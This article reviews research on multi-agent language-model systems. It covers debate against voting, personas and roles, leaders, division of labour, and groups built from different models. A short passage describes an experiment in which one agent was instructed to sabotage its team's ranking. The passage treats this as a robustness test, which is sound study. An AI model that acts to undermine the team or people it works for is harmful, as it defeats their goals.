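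Many current models reason at length before they answer, so a third alternative to voting and debate is to let a single agent use the whole budget for thinking. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cites an experiment by Tran and Kiela (2026) in which a single agent matched or beat debate when both had the same number of thinking tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so it is unclear whether discussion would still win at high budgets if the agents could already deliberate on their own.

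Multiple-choice tests also make headroom look larger than it is. If four agents guess at random among four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time. An agent that guesses correctly has no good argument for the other agents to recognise. Lucky guesses are rare in mathematics problems with numerical answers, so a correct minority answer there more often has sound working behind it.

Answers to open-ended tasks can't be tallied in a vote, because two good reports will never be identical. Choi and colleagues ran one small test of such a task, in which Qwen agents debated their summaries of 30 news articles. On a score based on word overlap with a reference summary, the best single agent got 0.276 without debate, and the best agent after three rounds of debate got 0.283. Discussion might be expected to help by removing false sentences, but removing one would barely change this score.

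## Role specialisation

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the same instructions. Role specialisation means giving agents different jobs. Researchers use the term for three practices that work in different ways, so success with one is weak evidence that the others work.

A persona describes who an agent is. For example, three agents might answer the same medical question as a cardiologist, a nurse and a pharmacist. A procedural role determines what an agent does in the discussion, such as proposing an answer, criticising it or leading the group. Division of labour gives each agent a separate part of the task, often with its own tools or documents.

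| Version | What differs between agents | Failure it should prevent | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | The description of who the agent is | All agents making the same mistake | The same agents without personas, or a vote |
| Procedural role | The agent's part in the discussion | Nobody checking an answer or settling a dispute | Agents without roles, on the same budget |
| Division of labour | The subtask, tools or documents | One agent running out of time or room in its prompt | One agent doing the whole job, on the same budget |

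In MetaGPT, which simulates a software company, the architect agent has a job title, a fixed place in the sequence after the product manager, and sole responsibility for writing the design. A team like this could beat a single agent even if the job titles contributed nothing, because the fixed sequence and separate tasks could account for the improvement.

### Personas

Agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a vote or debate can improve their answers. Giving each agent a different persona is supposed to vary how the model approaches a question, so that the agents make different mistakes and the group can outvote or correct them. This works only if the personas don't add many mistakes of their own.

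Personas have limited room to improve a majority vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and three agents are each right 70% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their vote is also right 70% of the time. If personas made their mistakes independent without lowering each agent's accuracy, the vote would be right 78% of the time. But if playing a character also lowered each agent's accuracy to 65%, the vote would be right only 72% of the time, and at 63% it would fall to 69%, worse than without personas. Real agents already differ somewhat from run to run, so the possible gain from personas is smaller than in this example.

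The best-known early evidence for role specialisation comes from ChatEval, a system that Chan and colleagues published in 2023. Its agents take on personas such as a critic, a psychologist and a news author, and discuss which of two chatbot answers is better. When Chan and colleagues gave all the agents the same role description, the group no longer did better than a single agent.

The task of judging which of two answers is better may have suited personas unusually well, because the judgement depends partly on what a reader values. A critic and a member of the public can reasonably disagree, so personas can bring in criteria that a plain prompt leaves out. This benefit may not extend to questions with one right answer, such as one about a chemical formula.

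In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tested whether adding personas to prompts helps models answer factual questions. They tried 162 personas on 2,410 questions, using models from four families. The personas did not improve accuracy compared with prompts that had none. Choosing the best persona for each question after checking the answers did raise accuracy, but with 162 attempts at a question, some are likely to be right by luck. Methods for choosing a persona in advance often did no better than picking at random.

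Those tests used one agent at a time, so they don't show whether personas help a group by leading its agents to make different mistakes. They are evidence against the simpler idea that telling an agent it is a doctor makes it more accurate at medicine.

That idea also faces the objection in principle that a persona adds no knowledge. An agent labelled a cardiologist has no information that the other agents lack. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes personas from real differences in expertise, which come from different training or information. In some of the paper's experiments, one agent had useful knowledge regardless of its title, because its prompt contained the reasoning behind NASA's ranking of survival equipment for a crash on the moon.

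Models don't always use what they know, and a persona's title may prompt them to use more of it, but a title is a vague prompt. An instruction to check for drug interactions specifies what the agent should look for without giving it a pharmacist persona. An experimenter would have to compare the two prompts to show that the persona itself matters.

### Proposers, critics and the order of speaking

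Procedural roles, such as proposer and critic, have a different rationale. An agent that has settled on an answer may struggle to generate alternatives, so a second agent that isn't committed to that answer should be better at finding its faults. This helps only if the critic can tell good answers from bad ones, the proposer accepts sound objections and resists unsound ones, and a judge resolves any remaining disagreement. Requiring the critic to object even when it finds no fault is a separate rule with its own problems.

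How precisely the instructions define each role can matter a good deal. In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) had five agents score school essays from 1 to 6, speaking in a fixed order. The first proposed a score, the second cited evidence from the essay, and the third explained why the evidence supported the score. The fourth could argue for a higher or lower score or agree, and a judge made the final decision. All five ran Qwen 2.5 72B and had the marking rubric in their prompts. The final score matched the human score on 20 of 72 essays, while random guessing would have matched about 12.

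In debates that ended with the wrong score, the agents referred to the rubric less as they exchanged proposals and challenges. The researchers therefore stopped the second and third agents from proposing scores and required the third to name a rubric criterion before judging whether the essay met it. Exact matches rose to 29 of 72. The test used the same essays that had revealed the problem, so the new instructions may fit those essays better than others. It also compared only two versions of one team, and a single agent told to work through the rubric criterion by criterion might have improved as much.

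An agent with a procedural role usually also has a fixed place in the order of messages, and that place can affect the result by itself. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, isolated this effect by using no role prompts. They use "role" to mean an agent's position together with the view it holds. Their agents answered separately, then read everyone else's answers as a list and revised their own. They compared a fixed order, a random order, one with the right answers first, and one with the right answers last, which they call Truth Last.

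Truth Last was clearly the most accurate order on puzzles about logic and geometric shapes, in tests repeated 20 times with two small Qwen models. The fixed and random orders did not differ significantly. With Qwen2.5-3B, Truth Last raised accuracy by 22.8 percentage points on both kinds of puzzle. With GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, it raised accuracy by only about three or four points.

Nobody can use Truth Last in practice, because it requires knowing which answers are right. Zhang and colleagues propose Multi-Agent Debate Consistency (MADC) as a substitute. After each round, the harness scores each agent by how many others agree with it, then puts the highest-scoring agent last. This added 8.8 points on the logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-3B, 3.6 with the 7-billion-parameter version, and 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini.

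MADC in effect gives the most popular answer the most influential position. It therefore shares the weakness of the majority-following rules that Choi and colleagues tried, under which debate still did worse than a plain vote. MADC's gains are also measured against ordinary debate, so they don't show that reordering the agents works better than using the same number of tokens for more votes.

The experiment is more useful as a warning about how to test roles. If agents give extra weight to the last message they read, they will do so even when it is wrong. If a designer adds a critic that always speaks last and accuracy rises, the improvement may come from the critic's instructions or from its position. Shuffling the speaking order would separate the two effects, but Motger and colleagues found that researchers whose agents take turns rarely control for order.

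### Leaders

A leader is meant to solve a different problem, in which every agent sees that a decision is needed but leaves it to the others. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies this problem among agents that each serve a different person and share a scarce resource. In one simulation, between 4 and 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight. The jobs share a token budget too small to complete them all. The score is the value of the finished work as a share of the best achievable.

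Teams of equals did much worse than a single agent serving all the users. With Claude Opus 5, the teams reached 30% of the best possible value even though their agents could message each other, while the single agent reached 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Many agents in the teams never acted, and in Sonnet 5 teams the share that did fell from 66% with four agents to 10% with sixteen.

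The researchers then added a leader with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the leader could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every size. Versions whose leader was told to rank jobs by value also beat the single agent with four or eight users, but not with sixteen.

In a similar simulation, teams needed an agreed order of priorities, and a leader was only one way to supply it. Four agents each had a code fix to merge before a release deadline, but there wasn't time to merge all four. Teams without a leader achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers gave every agent the release manager's order of priorities and added a leader that announced which fix to drop, and scores rose to 97% for both models. But Opus 5 agents given the priorities did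 about as well without a leader, and so did Sonnet 5 agents once their instructions also told them to drop the last fix.

Some failures can be fixed without giving any agent a special role. At a simulated clinic, agents that had all the relevant facts still often failed to book urgent patients, offering them a later date or a place on a waiting list instead. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised the success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3% without a leader. For group food orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues got better results with a harness rule that blocked agents from committing to an order until they had read their messages.

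These agents also had competing loyalties, unlike a team working for one person, so some of the leader's value may have come from settling conflicts between users. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a leader made little difference when groups of agents shared a single project. Each group had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups formed their own teams, some were told which teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent to assign the work. All three arrangements produced bad games that were hard to understand and did not run at a speed suited to humans. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in game design. A leader can rank jobs by value if it has the values, but being put in charge does not improve its taste.

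### Dividing the work

Division of labour is the most straightforward reason to specialise roles. A long job may not fit in one agent's prompt, but several agents can each hold only what their part requires. They can also work on independent parts at the same time. Giving agents different tools or documents, unlike giving them different personas, changes what they can do. For example, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans how to investigate a question and then creates other agents to search for different information in parallel.

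All of this assumes that the job splits into largely independent parts, that each agent passes on what the next one needs, and that the benefits outweigh the overhead of coordination.

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from 2023, set the pattern for dividing software work among agents. MetaGPT's agents communicate through documents instead of free conversation. The architect's design specifies the files and how they connect, and a project manager turns it into a list of tasks for the engineers. The agents post their documents to a shared pool, and each reads only the kinds its role needs. ChatDev's agents converse, but only the result of each phase's conversation passes to the next.

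Both designs keep prompts short by discarding material, which creates the main weakness of a pipeline. If the architect writes "store the date" without a format, the engineer may choose day-month while the tester expects month-day. The risk grows with each hand-off. If each one preserves everything important 95% of the time, four in a row all succeed only 81% of the time.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists four ways that hand-offs between agents can fail. Information can go missing, become corrupted, or contain references that the next agent interprets differently. The next agent may also be unable to do the task it receives. Documents with required fields help with missing information, but they don't stop an agent from filling in a field incorrectly.

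*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed catalogue of such problems. It defines 14 types of failure, based on close analysis of 150 transcripts, and provides a collection of more than 1,600 annotated transcripts from seven multi-agent frameworks. Human annotators agreed well on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

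The 14 failure types fall into three groups. Design failures include agents ignoring their task or role, repeating steps, or not recognising when to stop. Failures between agents include withholding information, ignoring what another agent said, and guessing instead of asking for clarification. Verification failures include stopping too early and approving work after a superficial check. For example, a tester that only confirms that a chess program starts will miss that it allows illegal moves.

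The catalogue can help identify why a particular team failed. It doesn't show how much harm using a team causes, because a single agent can also ignore instructions, repeat itself or check its work badly. Only the failures between agents are specific to teams, and even those have a counterpart when a single agent overlooks something earlier in its own transcript. Measuring the harm from dividing work requires comparing the team with a single agent on the same tasks.

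### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran that comparison on six benchmarks where agents use tools over many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and an aggregator joined their outputs. In the second, agents debated as equals. In the third, a lead agent split up the work and combined the results. The fourth added some direct communication between the workers to the third design. Every design had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team had fewer steps than the single agent.

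| Average success | One agent | Lead and workers | Best of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |

The last column is biased in favour of teams because it shows only the best of four designs, chosen after the results were known. Even so, teams have a large advantage on only one benchmark and a large disadvantage on another. Averaged over all team designs and benchmarks, the relative change from using a team was −0.3%.

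Transcripts from the two extremes show why they differ. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team with a lead assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so two of the three subtasks were pointless, and discussing them used up steps needed for planning. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. The lead could then combine three bodies of evidence that a single agent had explored only thinly.

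It is less clear that dividing the work caused the whole gain in finance. The agents that debated as equals scored 61%, almost as high as the team with a lead agent. Agents that never communicated improved on the single agent by 57%, compared with 81% for the team with a lead agent. So having several agents look into the question and combining their findings was enough to get about 70% of that team's improvement. The experiment varied who communicated with whom and did not separately test specialised tools or skills, so it doesn't show how much those would add.

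A lead agent could help a team by catching other agents' mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that, relative to a single agent, coordination failures multiplied wasted effort by 17.2 in teams without communication and by 4.4 in teams with a lead. These estimates come from an analysis of tokens in transcripts and are not rates of wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and the token-based estimate had no significant relationship with success once the researchers controlled for other team features.

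Kim and colleagues propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is plausible because a strong single agent leaves less to improve, while the coordination overhead stays the same. The exact threshold is less certain because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, and the numerator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The office tasks are also an exception, since a single agent already scored 63% on them and the debating team scored slightly higher.

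Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the cases held out from fitting, compared with 20% for random choice. However, measurements of coordination added little to predictions of success rates. A simpler version, using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, compared with 37.3% for the full version. An engineer can learn more from whether the parts of a job can proceed independently than from how many messages the agents exchange.

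Teams tend to use more tokens than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team needs 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens for equivalent tasks, because agents duplicate context, send messages and summarise their results for each other. The guide also warns that elaborate teams with separate planners, workers and reviewers can use more tokens on coordination than on the work.

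Even with more capable models, the extra spending on teams is not clearly worthwhile. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on a programming benchmark, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium and maximum reasoning effort. In the teams, a lead agent could create other agents, assign them parts of the task and combine their results. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the scores differed significantly in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can improve performance, but that paying for more reasoning by one agent is an alternative worth considering.

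### Letting agents choose their own work

Searching software for security flaws is easy to divide among agents, since each can examine a file without waiting for the others. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on whether coordination helps. It compared the usual method, which assigns independent agents to particular sections of code, with a group of 45 agents that received identical instructions to search 15 open-source projects. The agents in this group shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

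| Claude Mythos Preview | Independent agents | 45 agents with a forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |

Anthropic describes the coordinated group and the independent agents as comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories, where the independent agents had instructions to look. The forum, the reviewing and the arbiter therefore didn't noticeably raise or clearly lower the number of tokens used per finding there, though with only 21 flaws on one side, the comparison can't detect a modest difference. Coordination seems to have cut tokens per finding by two thirds overall, but about half of the group's findings were outside the core directories.

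The larger effect was on where the agents looked. Agents with the forum could search wherever they expected flaws to be easiest to find. They built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although no prompt had assigned them a speciality. The two methods had only 12 findings in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Running both methods would have found more flaws than either did alone.

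The independent agents lacked both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. With that freedom but no forum, they might also have found the easy flaws outside the core directories, or they might have wasted effort by all choosing the same places. Such overlap is a real danger when agents run the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time created a code branch with the same name. In a third, agents had to make something impressive and could talk to each other, yet more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. A forum doesn't guarantee that agents will spread out, so a designer who needs them to cover different areas may still have to assign those areas.

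Work with many connected parts is harder to share in this way. In the game-building experiment, agents running the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but left much of their work unmerged. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked extensively on shared files and merged most of the results. Agents had begun to coordinate better on connected work as models improved, but this did not produce better games.

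### Deferring to the agent that knows best

Specialisation creates a further problem when the group has to produce a single answer, because the group benefits from one agent's greater knowledge only if the other agents give its answer more weight. Pappu and colleagues tested this with teams of four agents that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the problems came from research on human teams. In one, the group ranks 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon, and the error is the total distance of the items from their positions in NASA's ranking. One agent's prompt contained the expert information. Teams made 79% more error than that agent did alone. Telling everyone who the expert was did not narrow the gap, which was then 82%. On a similar task about a fire at sea, the gap was 56% when teams were not told who the expert was and 59% when they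 were. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert on such tasks once they know who it is.

Transcripts suggest that the agents were too willing to compromise. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged the argument but still proposed moving the heater up to eighth place. Teams that compromised more in this way made larger errors relative to the expert on two of the three tasks, and teams whose members deferred made smaller ones. Errors relative to the expert also grew as teams went from two to four to eight agents. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small and now old.

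Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of different models, including some much stronger ones, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks include SimpleQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions.

| Accuracy | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
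| Vote without discussion | 83% | 73% | 44% | 14% | 61% |
| Team, expert not named | 86% | 76% | 51% | 28% | 63% |
| Team, expert named | 86% | 83% | 60% | 36% | 75% |
| Best single model | 86.5% | 78% | 52% | 29% | 73.5% |
| At least one model right | 91.8% | 88.8% | 62.3% | 47.5% | 79.0% |

Teams without information on which model was the expert scored lower than their best member on every benchmark, though by two points or less on four of them. They scored higher than the vote, which gave the weaker models' answers equal weight and used much less computation.

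The loss of up to 41.1% reported in the paper's abstract comes from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the abstract applies it even to teams that did. It is measured against the last row of the table, a demanding standard that counts a question as solved if any of the four models gets it right, including by a lucky guess. By the same measure, the table implies losses of about 4% to 24% for teams that knew who the expert was. These teams also scored higher than the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

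Knowing which agent was the expert helped on the benchmarks but not on the survival tasks. The stronger models may be better at deferring to the expert. The form of the answer may also matter, since a group can compromise between two rankings but not between two multiple-choice options.

In another experiment, the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's performance barely suffered, perhaps because the same averaging that weakened an expert's influence also weakened the saboteur's. A team that defers to whoever seems most authoritative would lose some of this protection.

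Naming the expert is also difficult in practice. On the benchmarks, the expert was the model that did best on each question, which the researchers knew only because they had the answers. A designer usually knows at most which model tends to be strongest on a type of question. If that knowledge is reliable, the harness can skip the discussion and send the question straight to that model, which takes far fewer model calls.

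## Groups built from different models

Running agents on different models, such as one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, makes them differ more substantially than giving them different personas, which changes only their prompts. In the strict version of this pattern, all agents get the same question and instructions, and only the model varies. Looser versions split six agents between two models, or also give each model its own persona.

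Using different models, like using personas, is meant to keep the agents from all making the same mistake. Different models are more likely to achieve this because, unlike personas, they have different knowledge from being trained separately.

A fair test of a group built from different models needs two baselines. The first is a vote on the members' opening answers, which shows whether discussion helps. The second is repeated sampling from the group's best model, which shows whether mixing models helps. Few experiments include both.

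### What a second opinion is worth

A second model helps most when its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 9% of questions, and the second model is right 70% of the time when the first is wrong. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, where 1 means they are always wrong on the same questions, they are both wrong on 19.5% of questions, and the second model is right only 35% of the time when the first is wrong.

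The formula that Liu and colleagues used for similar answers converts such correlations into an effective group size, the number of independent agents that a group is worth. For *n* agents whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of *r*, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The formula for effective group size comes from comparing variances. Each agent scores 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and *v* is the variance of that score. Among *m* independent agents, the share that are wrong has variance *v*/*m*. Among *n* agents whose scores have pairwise correlation *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective group size is the *m* that makes the two variances equal, which is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Five agents with *r* = 0.5 therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7 independent ones.

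| Effective group size | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 agents | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 agents | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited agents | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Three agents with a correlation of 0.2 are worth more than any number of agents with a correlation of 0.5. This is the best argument for mixing models, since adding copies of one model does not lower the correlation.

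The formula is only an approximation, however. It treats all agents as equally accurate and matches the variance of the group's errors, which doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. For example, if three agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and *r* = 0.5 for every pair, their effective group size is 1.5, but their vote could be right anywhere from 59.5% to 80.5% of the time. The pairwise correlations are the same whether every disagreement has two right agents outvoting a wrong one, which gives 80.5%, or two wrong agents outvoting a right one, which gives 59.5%.

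On questions with more than two options, the group's accuracy also depends on whether agents that are wrong choose the same wrong answer, since wrong answers rarely win a vote when split among several options.

### Shared misconceptions

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, developed a theory of how groups of similar models get stuck on a shared mistake. They model an agent as first inferring the idea behind a question, which they call a latent concept, and then answering on the basis of that concept. The weight that an agent gives to a concept *θ* is proportional to

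P(*θ*) × P(*x* | *θ*) × P(*z*₁ | *θ*) × … × P(*zₙ* | *θ*),

where *x* is the question and *z*₁ to *zₙ* are the answers it has read. Each answer multiplies the weight, so repetition has a powerful effect. Suppose that an agent's own reading of the question favours the right concept by ten to one, and that it then reads five answers that are each twice as likely under a wrong concept. Together they multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and the agent now favours the wrong concept by 3.2 to one. It has treated the five answers as five separate pieces of evidence, even though they may be five copies of one model making one mistake.

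Estornell and Liu derive three results from this model:

- In a group of identical models, the probability that a round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the group grows.
- As the number of similar answers grows, the concept they share comes to determine an agent's next response, and the question itself loses its influence.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy. A model has a misconception if a wrong concept seems to it to fit a certain kind of question better than the right one does, more than half the time.

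The first two results describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is among three or five agents. The second holds regardless of which models wrote the answers. Mixing models therefore helps only if the models disagree, and Estornell and Liu expect different models to share many misconceptions because their training data overlap.

In an experiment that supported the basic mechanism, agents read eleven answers from a previous round and were more likely to give a particular answer the more often it appeared among the eleven. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* describes a related effect, in which small biases in individual models grow into a strong bias in the group. In that work, differences between agents made the shift to a biased consensus less abrupt.

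Estornell and Liu propose three ways to change what agents read between rounds. Diversity pruning passes on only the answers that differ most from each other, while quality pruning keeps those most closely related to the question. For both, the harness compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors it finds in an answer, refutes them and makes a minimal correction.

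Diversity pruning helps when most agents are wrong, and the theorem supporting it assumes that at least half of them share a misconception. When most agents are right, it discards good answers. For example, if four of five agents are right and the harness keeps the two most different answers, the share of right answers falls from 80% to 50%. Quality pruning assumes that relevant answers tend to be right, but a wrong sum is just as relevant to an arithmetic question as the correct one. Refutation requires a model to recognise a misconception that it may share.

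Some of the three methods lowered accuracy when used alone, but using all three together improved on ordinary debate in 24 of 28 comparisons, usually by six percentage points or less. Estornell and Liu did not compare the result with a vote on the same budget, and refutation requires extra model calls for every debater.

### Weaker members

The same experiments included groups split evenly between two models. The table shows their accuracy after ten rounds of debate without any of the three changes. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

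| Six agents | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-3.5 | 84% | 74% | 63% | 88% |
| All Llama 3 8B | 78% | 70% | 55% | 33% |
| All Mistral 7B | 82% | 65% | 51% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | 82% | 73% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral | 83% | 69% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama 3 and Mistral | 80% | 69% | 49% | 22% |

None of the twelve results for mixed groups was higher than the result for six copies of the better model. On arithmetic, replacing half of the GPT-3.5 agents with Mistral lowered accuracy from 88% to 56%, barely above the 53% that GPT-3.5 scored without debate. After the three changes to the debate were added, only one mixed group beat both of its same-model counterparts, by two points on BoolQ.

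The mixed groups look better when compared with the average of the two same-model groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 together scored 76% on arithmetic, well above the average of 60.5%, so the weaker agents evidently gained more than the stronger ones lost. Across all twelve cases, five mixed groups scored above the average, five scored below it and two matched it. An engineer who doesn't know which model is better might accept that result to avoid the risk of choosing the weaker one, but an engineer who knows would do better to use only the stronger model.

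A simple vote has the same problem. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time on two-option questions and two others are each right 65% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, a vote among the three is right only 78.7% of the time, less often than the strongest model alone. The weaker models must each be right at least two thirds of the time for the vote to match the strongest model. If they reach 70%, the vote is right 82.6% of the time. Correlated errors usually raise the two-thirds threshold.

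This may explain why the mixed teams that Pappu and colleagues tested did better by discussing than by voting. Discussion can therefore be more useful in a mixed group than in a same-model group. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* also found that mixed groups more often overturned a wrong initial majority than same-model groups did.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one of the best-known arguments for mixing models, reports that existing debate methods often fail to beat self-consistency, even with more computation, and that using different models improves them. But a debate method can improve and still not beat the best available model on the same budget. If a debate among copies of a weak model improves when a strong model joins, the improvement may come from the strong model's own answers rather than from the variety.

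In a standard Mixture-of-Agents system, the proposers run different models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li et al., 2025) compared this design with Self-MoA, which draws all the proposals from the single strongest model. Self-MoA often produced better results. The model's answers vary somewhat from sample to sample, so the aggregator still has different proposals to combine, and none of them comes from a weaker model. The version of Mixture-of-Agents that did well in the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues also used one model throughout.

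Mixing models is most promising when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. A designer can check both conditions before building anything by giving each candidate model the same questions with known answers. The results show each model's accuracy and how often each pair of models fail on the same questions. They also show how a vote among the models compares with a vote among an equal number of samples from the best model.

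### When the majority is wrong

If different models have different knowledge, sometimes only one of them will give the right answer, and a majority vote will discard it. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with three agents running GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered 1,754 questions independently and then debated for two rounds. Each agent also had its own persona, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models.

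After the debate, the three agents were still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits. Majority voting scored 74.3%, and a rule that sided with the lone agent only when it was right would have scored 84.3%.

He and colleagues attribute these overlooked answers to correlated errors, but independent agents would produce them too. When three independent agents, each right 75% of the time, split two to one on a two-option question, the lone agent is right a quarter of the time. Lowering the correlation between agents therefore does not stop voting from sometimes overruling a correct minority.

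Siding with every minority would have lowered accuracy by 19.2 points, so the difficulty is recognising which minorities are right. He and colleagues trained a classifier, which is not a language model, on 22 features of each debate. These features include whether the lone agent kept its position throughout, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other agents endorsed its reasoning. Eight of them come from GPT-4o, which assessed the quality of the arguments without seeing the correct answer.

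| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |

The classifier recovered about a sixth of the ten available points. It did best on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, where all eleven of its reversals were right. This fits the idea that a lone correct calculation is easier to recognise than a lone correct opinion. On commonsense questions, only three of its five reversals were right, although the minority was right in almost half of the splits.

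These gains are probably somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each benchmark using the same predictions on which they report the gains. With one cut-off for all six benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points, and they also picked that cut-off after seeing the results. The method also needs past debates with known answers for training.

He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. But the judge was also much less cautious than the classifier. It reversed 164 majorities, while the classifier reversed 48 because He and colleagues had tuned its cut-off to prevent bad reversals. A judge that intervened only when it was very confident might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from shared blind spots. Removing GPT-4o's assessments from the classifier lowered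 its score by only 0.29 points, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the agents' behaviour during the debate.

### Variety in open-ended work

Variety is part of the goal when a group has to produce ideas, whereas on questions with one right answer it is useful only for reaching that answer. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal. They repeated this 50 times for each of 20 topics and measured how much the 50 proposals on each topic differed. Their main measure, the Vendi score, is the effective number of distinct ideas, which ranges from 1 if all 50 proposals are identical to 50 if they have nothing in common.

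Groups of three agents playing first-year PhD students scored 2.75 when all three agents ran DeepSeek-V3. Groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, and they scored higher on 19 of the 20 topics. Adding agents that ran the same model raised scores much less. In a different set of groups, all running DeepSeek-V3, the average rose from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven.

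A smaller test appears to contradict the main result. On five topics, mixed groups of PhD students scored 2.64, slightly below the 2.75 of the single-model groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that groups without a hierarchy are already so varied that mixing models adds nothing, but such groups showed a clear gain in their own 20-topic experiment. The smaller test is weaker evidence because it used only 25 proposals per topic, which tends to lower the Vendi score, and compared five topics with an average over twenty.

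In the same small test, mixing models raised the score from 2.20 to 2.94 for groups of senior researchers from different fields. For groups with a leader, it rose from 2.29 to 2.62, although that difference could be due to chance. Agents in single-model groups with a leader were deferential. They opened with phrases such as "Building on…" in about 61% of sessions and openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. Chen and colleagues therefore blame the loss of variety mainly on how agents interact, and see using different models as one way to disrupt that pattern.

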